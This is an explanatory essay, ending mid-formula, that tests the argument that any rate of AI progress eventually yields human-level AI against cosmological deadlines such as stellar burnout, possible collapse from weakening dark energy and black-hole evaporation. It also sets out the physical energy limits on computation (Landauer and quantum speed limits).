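# Whether the heat death of the universe limits progress toward human-level AI

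## The argument that any rate of progress is enough

The heat death of the universe is a state in which no differences in energy remain that could do work, so no star would shine and no computer would run. Physicists have discussed it since the 1850s. It bears on a common argument about artificial intelligence (AI), which holds that as long as machines keep improving at any rate, they will one day match human intelligence and then pass it. Because the argument sets no minimum rate, the progress it describes could take a very long time, and heat death is a reason to doubt that the time available is unlimited. How much this doubt matters depends on factors such as how long the energy will last and how much computing a machine with human abilities needs.

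### Harris's argument

A widely watched statement of the argument comes from the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk of June 2016. Anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming, he told his audience, must find something wrong with one of three assumptions. With the conclusion added, the argument is this:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
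2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.
4. So, unless something interrupts the work, people will eventually build machines with general intelligence, and then machines that surpass human beings.

Harris defines general intelligence as the ability to think flexibly across many domains. The brain has this ability and consists of atoms, so some arrangement of atoms can produce it. He expects people to keep improving intelligent machines because intelligence is so useful to them, and they want to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand their economies. He also thinks the range of possible intelligence very likely extends far beyond the cleverest person who ever lived. Even a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would outdo the team through speed, since electronic circuits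 work about a million times faster than biochemical ones.

None of these steps involves a rate. In Harris's words, "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". He saw no need for exponential growth or for the continuation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He was responding to researchers who took comfort in a date fifty or a hundred years away. He called this a non sequitur, because people would still reach that point and nobody knows how long it will take to prepare. This is a fair response to those researchers, but "any progress", taken literally, also includes progress so slow that it would need a trillion trillion years, and Harris doesn't address that case in the talk.

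The argument does make an exception for interruptions, giving sudden disasters such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid as examples. A year earlier, Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, had worded the exception more broadly, to cover the case where people destroy themselves "or meet our end some other way". On a strict reading, that wording includes heat death. But if the argument allows for interruptions, the rate of progress matters, because slower progress leaves more time for an interruption to happen first. When Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, summarized the argument for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from technology, he listed the three assumptions as all that one needs to accept and left out the exception.

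### The premise about time

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *D* be the distance still to cover before machines reach the human level, on whatever scale one likes, and let *r* be the progress that people make each year. At a steady rate, arrival takes *D*/*r* years. That number is finite for every *r* above zero, which is the truth in the claim that any progress is enough. Now suppose that only *T* years are available. Arrival then requires *D*/*r* to be no greater than *T*, so *r* must be at least *D*/*T*. The minimum rate falls to zero only if *T* has no limit. (Progress that shrinks from year to year might never cover the distance even in unlimited time, which is a separate difficulty.)

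For every rate of progress, some length of time is enough to reach human-level AI. It does not follow that the time the universe actually provides is enough for every rate. That conclusion requires the further premise that time and resources do not run out first.

Two philosophers have written more careful versions of the argument, and they deal with this premise differently. Nick Bostrom proposed what he calls the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which he circulated as a draft in 2007. He conjectures that if efforts in science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

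Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that it would stay out of reach "even after an indefinitely prolonged development effort". Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A shortage of time would not make the conjecture false in either way. But if heat death stops all research, the conjecture's condition that research continues is not met, and the conjecture then implies nothing about which capabilities people will have obtained by that date.

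The missing premise appears later in the same paper, where Bostrom asks whether technology might level off for good because further advances are too difficult. He answers that if the difficulty consists of many steps, each of them feasible, humanity could solve the problem "given enough time", and he adds that timescales are not his concern at that point. He also sets aside whether physics limits the survival of intelligent life. These are reasonable choices in a paper that mostly discusses hundreds or thousands of years. But he also asks sceptics to say whether they doubt ultimate feasibility or merely the timescale, and if the universe leaves only limited time, a doubt about timescale can also be a doubt about feasibility, because a series of feasible steps is not feasible as a whole if it takes longer than the time available.

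In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) starts from the premise that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", and by "before long" he means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. He had in mind disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, and active prevention. He did not count everything that might prevent AI as a defeater, because the premise would then come close to "it will happen unless it doesn't".

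Chalmers noticed that this scheme allows two ways to classify running out of energy. A shortage of resources could be a defeater, an unfavorable circumstance that keeps people from using a capacity they have, which leaves his premise true. It could also mean that people never had the capacity, which makes the premise false. He thought the choice mattered little. He granted that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources such as energy, and that nobody can expect speed and intelligence to grow forever on finite energy. But he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably be enough for many generations of machines beyond the human level.

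Chalmers therefore needs only a few centuries of usable energy, but his argument depends on a definite claim about the speed of progress, which people who expect slow progress can dispute. Harris avoids this objection by making no claim about speed, but his argument requires as much time as the slowest progress would take, so heat death is mainly a problem for arguments like his.

### What heat death is

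Usable energy, which physicists call free energy, is the part of energy that can do work. It can run out even though energy never disappears. A steam engine, for example, works because its boiler is hotter than the room around it. As heat flows from the boiler to the room, the engine turns some of it into motion. Once the boiler has cooled to the temperature of the room, the engine stops, even though the boiler and room together hold as much energy as before.

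Entropy measures the loss. When an amount of heat *Q* flows into a body at temperature *T*, in kelvin, the body's entropy rises by *Q*/*T*. When heat flows out, the entropy falls by *Q*/*T*. Suppose that 600 joules of heat leak from a large body at 600 kelvin into a large body at 300 kelvin. The hot body loses 600/600 = 1 joule per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 600/300 = 2, so the total rises by 1 although the total energy is unchanged. A perfect engine running between the two bodies could have turned 300 of those joules into work. This lost work equals the rise in entropy multiplied by the temperature of the colder body.

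By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings does not fall, apart from brief chance fluctuations. A refrigerator, a plant or a computer can lower its own entropy only by raising the entropy around it by at least as much.

Physicists soon applied this reasoning to the whole world. William Thomson (1852), in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*, argued that friction, heat conduction and most absorption of light waste mechanical energy in a way that nothing can fully reverse. The energy still exists in another form, but it can no longer be used. Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin, concluded that the earth must become unfit for human life within a finite time.

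Hermann von Helmholtz extended the conclusion to the universe in a public lecture, *On the Interaction of Natural Forces* (1854). He divided the universe's energy into heat that must remain heat and a remainder that can still change form. Every natural process turns some of the second part into the first, until everything has the same temperature, all change stops, and the universe enters a state of "eternal rest". Rudolf Clausius introduced the word "entropy" in *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie* (1865), where he reduced the matter to two sentences: the energy of the universe is constant, and its entropy tends toward a maximum.

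Some people looked for a way around Thomson's conclusion. Within months of his paper, the Scottish engineer William Rankine suggested that radiant heat might reflect off the outer limits of the medium between the stars, refocus and relight dead stars. According to Meisel's history of these debates, *On the Age of the Universe*, Rankine did not persist with the idea, and he quietly accepted Thomson's conclusion in his later work.

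Thomson, Helmholtz and Clausius established a direction but gave no date for the end. Thomson's finite period applied to the earth. Helmholtz placed the death of the universe "after an infinite period of time", and he added that the whole inference depended on the law proving universally correct. Clausius wrote of a final state that the universe approaches, but if the universe never quite reaches that state, the state does not by itself set a deadline. A deadline depends on how much usable energy is within reach and how fast it drains away, which are questions for modern cosmology.

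The name "heat death" is also a little misleading, since an endlessly expanding universe would be extremely cold by then. Some physicists doubt that the entropy of a whole universe can be properly defined, partly because of gravity. For the prospects of AI, a weaker claim is enough, namely that any civilization eventually runs out of usable energy.

### Human-level AI and the counting of operations

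Human-level AI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. This is stricter than Chalmers's requirement of a system at least as intelligent as an average human, because no average human can do the work of surgeons, translators and mathematicians together. It is also more definite than the flexible thinking Harris describes, since a machine could think flexibly and still be worse than people at many jobs. Like Chalmers's argument, the definition concerns what a system can do and leaves open whether it is conscious.

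An operation is one elementary step of computing. In AI systems it is usually one floating-point calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A computation budget is the total number of operations that a given amount of energy can power.

Such totals are too long to write out, so they appear as powers of ten, where 10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. To multiply two powers of ten, one adds the exponents. A computer that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^22 in a year, which is about 3 × 10^7 seconds. The notation makes large gaps look small. That computer would need about 30 years to perform 10^24 operations and about 30 million years to perform 10^30.

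### Too little time, or too few operations

Heat death could defeat the argument in two ways, and they call for different evidence.

People might have too little time to build human-level AI, because it takes discoveries as well as computing. If discoveries come slowly enough, usable energy will run out before the last necessary discovery, however little energy the finished machine would need. Whether this happens depends on how long usable energy lasts and how fast the field advances.

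Alternatively, creating a human-level system might take more operations than all the energy within reach can power. Rapid progress in building faster computers would not help then, because a faster computer that uses the same energy per operation only uses up the supply sooner. Only operations that use less energy, or a method that needs fewer of them, would help. The length of cosmic history matters here only because it affects how much energy people can collect.

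Shortages of time and energy are partly related. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so the more slowly a civilization advances, the less energy it has left for computation. But a universe could have plenty of one and little of the other, so an argument that there is plenty of time does not show that there is plenty of energy.

### When the question is practical

The claim that any rate of progress is enough could be strictly false without misleading anyone about anything important. Whether it is true matters in practice if the answer would change a forecast or decision that someone makes now. According to Bostrom, this is worth caring about because beliefs about humanity's future shape decisions in private life and public policy, often as unstated assumptions.

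A forecaster can apply the test by making two estimates of the chance of human-level AI within, say, two hundred years, one supposing that usable energy will last forever and the other that it will run out when cosmologists expect. If the two estimates agree, heat death has no bearing on that forecast. They would differ if the task needed more operations than the universe can supply, or if the universe had less time left than people assume. A forecast with no end date must also account for the slowest believable rate of progress, which might put human-level AI after usable energy runs out.

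A government deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI would want to know if there could never be enough available energy to produce it, because preparing would then waste money. But the government would have no reason to change its plans if the limit ruled out only rates of progress far slower than anyone expects.

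## How long the universe can supply usable energy

The Earth will become too hot for people in about a billion years, but the largest black holes may not finish evaporating for 10^100 years. The time available to build human-level AI depends on which energy sources a civilization can use between those dates, and on whether the universe lasts long enough for it to use them.

Much of the timetable comes from *A Dying Universe* (1997), by the astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin. They assumed that the laws of physics will stay the same and that physicists already know the relevant ones, and they warned that later dates are less certain. In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which changes the later part of their account.

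### The Earth, the Sun and the last stars

The Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium in its core. As helium builds up, the core contracts and heats, and the Sun brightens by roughly a tenth every billion years. In about a billion years, the Sun will probably be bright enough to evaporate the oceans. In about five billion years, long after people will have had to leave the Earth, the core will run out of hydrogen and the Sun will swell into a red giant. Adams and Laughlin left open whether it will swallow the Earth. If its outer layers reached the Earth, friction would drag the planet inward within about 50 years. But the Sun will also lose mass, which will weaken its pull and let the Earth's orbit widen, perhaps by enough to escape.

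Moving to a smaller star would gain far more time. A star lasts roughly 10^10 years × *M*^(−*α*), where *M* is its mass compared with the Sun's and *α* is between 3 and 4 for small stars. With *α* = 3, a star of a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts 10^13 years. Small stars burn their fuel slowly and use a larger share of it. In a star below about a quarter of the Sun's mass, gas circulates from the surface to the center, so nearly all the hydrogen eventually burns. Such stars are the most common kind, and about 80 percent of all stars ever formed have barely begun to age. Because small stars brighten as they age, our galaxy in a trillion years should still shine about as brightly as a typical galaxy does today.

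New stars will keep forming until the gas between the stars runs out. At the present rate, a typical spiral galaxy has enough gas for 5 to 15 billion years, but the rate falls as the gas thins. If the rate stays proportional to the remaining gas, going from 10^10 solar masses of gas to one takes ln(10^10), or about 23, times as long, which is 120 to 350 billion years. Dying stars also return some of their gas, and a little more falls in from outside. Allowing for these effects, Adams and Laughlin estimated that star formation will end between 10^12 and 10^14 years from now. The smallest stars will burn out at about the same time, so ordinary starlight will end by about 10^14 years from now.

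This is one of the more certain dates in the timeline because astronomers understand how stars burn. The main uncertainty is how quickly galaxies use their gas.

### After the stars

A civilization could find usable energy after the last star burned out. Adams and Laughlin calculate that about 88 percent of the mass left over from stars will be in white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars. Another 10 percent will be in brown dwarfs, which are too light to ignite, and about 2 percent in neutron stars, the very dense remains of heavy stars. Brown dwarfs keep almost all their hydrogen, so a civilization that could fuse hydrogen would have a large store of fuel.

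Occasionally, two brown dwarfs will collide and form a small star. For a galaxy with 10^11 brown dwarfs, Adams and Laughlin's figures imply about one collision every 100 billion years. If each collision made a star that lasted ten trillion years, about a hundred stars would be shining in the galaxy at any time, compared with 100 billion or more now.

Within about 10^19 years, most of the galaxy's dead stars will have escaped into intergalactic space, because close passes between stars give some of them enough speed to leave. Perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the galaxy's mass will remain, in a central black hole. A civilization that had not gathered its fuel by then would have to collect it from a much larger volume.

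Matter may not last forever, because many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons, which are found in every atom, eventually decay. Nobody has seen this happen, so experiments give only a lower limit on how long protons live. In 1997 Adams and Laughlin estimated that protons probably live 10^32 to 10^49 years if they decay in the simplest way, and could live as long as 10^200 years if the decay is more complicated. They assumed 10^37 years for their timetable, in which the last white dwarfs would be gone by about 10^39 years. The decay would release energy so slowly that a whole white dwarf would shine with only about 400 watts.

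### Black holes and the evaporation of dead stars

Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that a black hole slowly radiates its mass away. Its lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, so a black hole ten times as heavy lasts a thousand times as long. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would last about 10^67 years. One of 10^11 solar masses, comparable to a galaxy, would last 10^33 times as long, which gives the figure of 10^100 years. Most physicists accept the calculation, although nobody has observed the radiation.

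*An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) argued that white dwarfs and neutron stars should evaporate, as black holes are expected to. According to quantum theory, pairs of particles constantly appear in empty space and normally annihilate each other immediately. In curved space, the two particles can separate instead and become real particles that carry energy away. The object curving the space loses mass as a result. On this view, any dense object can evaporate this way, even if it has no event horizon, the boundary of a black hole from which nothing can return.

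In Falcke and colleagues' calculation, an object's lifetime depends mainly on its average density, *ρ*, and is proportional to *ρ*^(−3/2). A neutron star, at about 3 × 10^14 times the density of water, lasts about 10^68 years. A body as dense as water lasts (3 × 10^14)^(3/2), or about 10^22, times longer, or about 10^90 years. White dwarfs fall in between, at about 10^78 years. An earlier estimate they cite allowed white dwarfs to last up to 10^1100 years if protons do not decay.

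The result is in dispute because other physicists reject the mechanism. In *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023) criticized the earlier paper in which the same team introduced it. They pointed out that the team's method generally gives the wrong rate for particle creation by electric and magnetic fields, where the right answer is known. They also argued that steady radiation at late times requires a horizon, which dead stars lack. *Lectures in Quantum Gravity* (2024) raises a similar problem for the popular picture in which tides near a black hole pull pairs of particles apart. That picture seems to apply equally to space that never changes, where the theory allows no particle creation. Falcke and colleagues concede that their approximation fails for magnetic fields and would need further terms there, but they maintain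 that it works for purely electric fields and for black holes. They present their lifetimes as theoretical upper limits and see little hope of ever testing the effect on large objects.

The dispute has limited bearing on a civilization's power supply. If the calculation is right, an entire neutron star would emit only about 2 × 10^−29 watts, so evaporation would destroy a store of matter without supplying useful power. If the calculation is wrong and protons are stable, white dwarfs would outlast even the largest black holes and still contain some nuclear fuel, so 10^100 years would not be a strict limit.

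### How acceleration creates an event horizon

In 1997, astronomers could not yet rule out an endless supply of usable energy. If the universe had the right density and its expansion kept slowing, light would arrive from ever larger regions, some of which could collapse into ever larger black holes. Adams and Laughlin noted that such black holes could form faster than they evaporated. But the expansion is accelerating, which rules this out.

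Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. In the simplest account, it is a cosmological constant, an energy of space itself that has the same density everywhere and always. Matter thins out as space expands but a cosmological constant does not, so it eventually dominates and the expansion becomes exponential. A galaxy at distance *d* then recedes at a speed of *H* × *d*, where *H* is a fixed number. This speed reaches the speed of light, *c*, at a distance of *c*/*H*, which is called the event horizon. No signal that leaves from beyond the horizon can ever reach us, and no signal or spacecraft that we send can get there.

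Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put the horizon at about 18 billion light years and calculated how quickly other galaxies will disappear. They took our local supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters around us, to extend about 30 million light years. The horizon is about 5,000 times farther away, so anything now just outside the supercluster must recede by that factor to reach it. Exponential expansion will carry it that far in about 150 billion years and stretch light from beyond the supercluster by the same factor. Every further 150 billion years will stretch the light by another factor of 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, the total stretching will exceed a factor of 10^53, and even the most energetic gamma rays will have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon.

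So there is a deadline for collecting fuel from other galaxies, and it comes while small stars are still burning. A civilization that spends hundreds of billions of years on slow progress will be left with whatever gravity holds nearby. That is still an enormous amount of energy, but it is finite. (The horizon also gives space a lowest temperature, which affects the cost of computing.)

### Whether dark energy is weakening

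All of this assumes that the density of dark energy never changes. Since 2024 some evidence has suggested that it does.

The evidence comes largely from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. DESI measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the light of galaxies, and researchers use these measurements to build the largest three-dimensional map of the universe so far. The map will eventually cover almost 50 million galaxies, according to Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026). *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025), by Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, analyzed the first three years of data, which include more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, the very bright centers of distant galaxies.

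The method uses a particular distance between galaxies as a ruler. Sound waves in the hot early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be this far apart. The distance has since grown only with the expansion of space, so its apparent size at different distances from us shows how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Researchers combine these measurements with observations of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness is nearly always the same.

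Cosmologists test whether dark energy changes by fitting *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has *w* = −1 at all times. If *w* is greater than −1, the density falls as space expands. The usual formula is *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), where *a* is the size of cosmic distances relative to today, *w*₀ is the present value of *w*, and *w*ₐ describes how *w* changes over time.

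Researchers state the strength of the evidence in standard deviations (σ). If dark energy were constant and they had estimated their errors correctly, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Particle physicists usually require 5σ, a chance of less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports 3.1σ evidence for changing dark energy when the DESI team combined its map with the microwave background. Adding supernovae gave 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ, depending on which of three supernova catalogs the team used. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) notes that DESI's map alone does not strongly favor either constant or changing dark energy. It treats 3.1σ as the most reliable figure because that figure does not depend on the choice of catalog.

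The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou does not believe the result. The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but he told Schilling, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong." He sees no need to change the standard model, which fits other precise observations well. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is "very convinced" by DESI's measurement and finds the standard model unsatisfactory because it does not explain why dark energy exists.

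The 1 in 50,000 figure accounts for chance but not for calibration errors, which are a real concern with supernovae. If astronomers slightly misjudge the brightness of nearby supernovae relative to distant ones, the error can look like a change in dark energy. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calculated how such errors would shift *w*₀ and *w*ₐ, and from this derived how accurate the calibration has to be.

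The supernova catalog behind the 4.2σ figure came from the Dark Energy Survey (DES), a separate project with a telescope in Chile. When its team recalibrated the supernovae, the significance fell to 3.2σ. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, then tested five formulas for how *w* might change against three supernova catalogs and got between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. This partly supports Efstathiou, since the strongest evidence depended on calibration, although a preference for a changing *w* remained after the correction.

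The DES team's own final analysis, *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), also favors changing dark energy. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues combined 1,623 supernovae with the positions of about 9 million galaxies and the shapes of about 140 million. They used the shapes because the gravity of matter between us and distant galaxies slightly distorts the galaxies' images. To avoid bias, the team did not look at the result until they had settled their methods. The survey alone favored changing dark energy at 2.2σ, and adding DESI's map and the microwave background raised this to 3.0σ. Leaving out the supernovae still gave 2.6σ, so supernova calibration cannot fully explain the result.

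Other studies in 2026 gave mixed results. Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, left out the microwave background, used distorted galaxy images from a different survey, and found 2.4σ evidence that dark energy is changing. Most of that signal came from distance measurements that the other studies also used. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported that a catalog of almost 3,000 supernovae also favored change. But *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026), which used the clustering of galaxies in DESI's first data release, found no evidence of change beyond 2σ. Because these studies share much of their data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Together, they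 give a persistent hint of change at about 3σ.

In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further, suggesting that the expansion is not accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) called this a false alarm, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that astronomers were relieved to find the expansion still accelerating.

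Even if dark energy is weakening, it may keep accelerating the expansion. Acceleration requires *w* to stay below about −1/3 once dark energy dominates, and Abbott and colleagues found a present value of about −0.82. If *w* stayed there, the density of dark energy would fall by about 30 percent each time cosmic distances doubled, but the expansion would keep accelerating and there would still be an event horizon. If their best-fitting formula is instead extended into the future, *w* rises above −1/3 when distances are about 1.8 times today's, and dark energy then stops driving the acceleration. The formula describes the past and is not a good reason to prefer either future. Physicists need a theory of what dark energy is to predict which will happen.

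### A universe that collapses

One such theory gives a much earlier end. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) proposed that dark energy has two parts. The first is the energy of an axion field, which is associated with a hypothetical, extremely light particle. The second is a negative cosmological constant, which pulls space together. In their model, the axion field's energy currently outweighs the constant, so the expansion accelerates. As the field loses energy, the constant becomes dominant.

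The arithmetic is simple in an approximate version. Set the total energy density of the universe today at 1. The best fit gives matter 0.28, the axion field 2.33 and the negative constant −1.61. Suppose that from now on the field thins out as matter does. Then the expansion rate, relative to today's, obeys

rate² = 2.61/*a*³ − 1.61,

where 2.61 is the sum of the matter and the field. The first term shrinks as *a* grows but the second does not. The rate reaches zero when *a*³ = 2.61/1.61, at which point distances are about 1.17 times what they are now. Expansion then turns into contraction.

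In reality the field would take time to start thinning out, so Luu and colleagues also solved the full equations by computer. In that solution, expansion stops about 11 billion years from now, when distances are 1.69 times what they are today. The universe then collapses into a "big crunch" about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33 billion years. This would stop progress as completely as heat death, but it would happen while most small stars were still burning.

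Before DESI, *Supergravity, Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* (2002) described models of dark energy in which the universe could be expected to collapse within 10 to 20 billion years. Luu and colleagues' new contribution was to fit their model to measurements that seem to show dark energy changing.

This prediction is uncertain, partly because the data do not determine the negative constant very well. With average values in place of the best-fitting ones, the universe lasts about 40 billion years, and a constant of zero, which would let it expand forever, still fits the data. The argument also relied on the 4.2σ figure that has since fallen to 3.2σ. In this model, *w* never drops below −1, whereas the best fits to the recent data put it below −1 in the past. Luu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect new measurements to test it.

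The collapse is therefore a serious possibility but not the leading forecast. It would leave about one five-thousandth of the time that ordinary stars could otherwise supply energy.

Adams and Laughlin note that empty space might not be in its most stable state. If it dropped into a lower-energy state, the laws of physics as we know them would change completely. They give no date for this.

### Whether the second law applies to the whole universe

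If a whole universe has no well-defined entropy, there might be no maximum for the entropy to reach, which is an objection to heat death itself. Matter under gravity doesn't behave like a gas in a box, because a cloud of gas in space can collapse by itself and form hot stars. An expanding universe also never settles at one constant temperature.

Adams and Laughlin accept the point about temperature and agree that an expanding universe avoids the "classical" heat death that Helmholtz described. But they say a "cosmological" heat death could still occur, in which the universe keeps expanding, the entropy of each expanding region stops rising, and nothing is left that can do work.

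These doubts hardly matter for a single civilization, whose engines obey the second law whether or not the universe as a whole does. To avoid running out of usable energy, it would have to keep collecting more forever. Krauss and Starkman argued that it cannot. With a cosmological constant, it could only ever reach a limited region. Without one, more and more matter would come into view, but expansion would spread that matter ever more thinly as the civilization tried to collect it. Gravity is the best force for pulling in distant matter, but even a very heavy object can draw in matter only from a limited region before expansion overcomes its pull. They concluded that the recoverable energy is finite in any universe that expands forever. Their argument rests on fairly general models and is not a theorem, but it does not depend on whether the universe has a total entropy.

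### The deadlines

The table lists the deadlines in order, in years from now. The earliest serious deadline for the universe as a whole is the collapse. The two earlier deadlines matter only to people who have not left the Earth or the solar system.

| Event | Years from now | How firmly physicists know it |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth becomes too hot to live on | about 10^9 | Well understood, though the exact date is uncertain |
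| The Sun runs out of hydrogen in its core | about 5 × 10^9 | Very well understood |
| **The universe collapses** | **about 2 × 10^10** | **Speculative: requires changing dark energy and a negative cosmological constant** |
| Galaxies outside the local supercluster fade from view | 10^11 to 10^12 | Firm if dark energy is constant |
| Star formation ends and the last ordinary stars burn out | 10^12 to 10^14 | Fairly firm if the universe does not collapse |
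| Most dead stars escape from the galaxy | about 10^19 | Reasonable estimate |
| Protons decay | perhaps 10^37, possibly far later | Unknown: nobody has observed it |
| Neutron stars and white dwarfs evaporate | about 10^68 and 10^78 | Disputed |
| Black holes evaporate | about 10^67 for the mass of the Sun, up to 10^100 for the largest | Widely accepted but never observed |

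## How many operations that energy can pay for

A finite supply of energy limits computing only if computing requires some minimum amount of energy. It does, because a computer must give off heat when it erases information and must contain energy to work quickly. These requirements, together with the amount of matter within reach, determine how much computation a civilization can do.

### The cost of erasing a bit

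In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to 0 without keeping a record of what it held.

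The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, as Vakili (2026) shows in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*. A cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2. After the reset it certainly holds 0, so its entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Heat *Q* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

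Only some operations erase information. The operation AND takes two bits and returns 1 if both are 1, and otherwise 0. A result of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so the computer has lost information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses nothing, because anyone who sees the output can work out the input. Ordinary processors rely on operations like AND, so they erase roughly one bit per step. (Reversible computation, which erases nothing, could in principle avoid the cost.)

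Physicists could not test the limit for about five decades. According to the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), tests became possible once they could track a single microscopic particle and calculate the heat it gave off. Some experiments use optical tweezers, focused laser beams that hold a tiny bead in one of two positions. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) reports that experiments have come very close to the limit, although no practical device can reach it.

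One experiment in the review did erase a bit using less than *kT* ln 2 of energy. Its memory stored the bit in the position of a bead, which had more room in one position than in the other. Resetting the bead to the roomier position takes little energy, but moving it back to the tighter one to store new data takes extra. The average energy used over a full cycle of writing and erasing is still at least *kT* ln 2, so a computer that reuses its memory saves no energy this way.

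Present computers use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^−16 joules per operation, about 35,000 times the limit at room temperature.

A single floating-point operation involves many logical operations. Multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers by long multiplication requires 576 one-digit products (24 × 24) and about as many additions, each of which uses several logical operations. On conventional hardware, one floating-point operation therefore erases perhaps a few thousand bits. Dividing the number of possible bit erasures by 10^4 gives a cautious estimate of the number of possible floating-point operations.

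### The cost of speed

The other limit comes from quantum mechanics. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd argued that a computer containing energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/(*πħ*) operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds.

Lloyd relied on a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A bit has fully flipped only when a measurement could tell its new state from its old one with certainty. In quantum mechanics, a state is a sum of parts with definite energies *Eₙ*, measured from the lowest possible energy, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. If *pₙ* is the share of each part, the overlap between the state now and the state after a time *t* is

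*S* = Σ *pₙ* e^(−*iEₙt*/*ħ*).

The two states are perfectly distinguishable when *S* = 0. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof of the minimum time this takes. The proof uses the inequality cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/*π*)(*x* + sin *x*), which holds whenever *x* is zero or more. Averaging it over all the parts, with *x* = *Eₙt*/*ħ*, turns the cosines into the real part of *S* and the sines into minus its imaginary part. Both are zero when *S* = 0, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/(*πħ*), where *E* is the average energy. So *t* is at least *πħ*/(2*E*), and the system can make at most 2*E*/(*πħ*) such changes per second.

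Lloyd applied this limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total rate, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

To use all its energy for computing, this laptop would have to turn its entire mass into radiation and hot particles at about 600 million kelvin. Correcting its errors would also mean erasing bits, which releases heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would have to get rid of about 4 × 10^26 watts of heat, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that ordinary solid matter could perform about 10^40 operations per second, assuming that every atomic nucleus stores a bit and the bits interact as fast as the forces between nuclei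 and electrons permit.

Unlike the Landauer limit, the speed limit concerns energy that a computer needs but does not have to use up. The computer can draw energy from a battery, use it to flip a bit and return it. Given enough time, it can therefore perform any number of operations with a small amount of energy, as long as none of them erases information.

Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, combines the two costs in one formula. Apart from a small cost for setting up, a machine that erases *N* bits at a steady rate over a total time *t* needs at least

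*N* × (*kT* ln 2 + *h*/4*t*)

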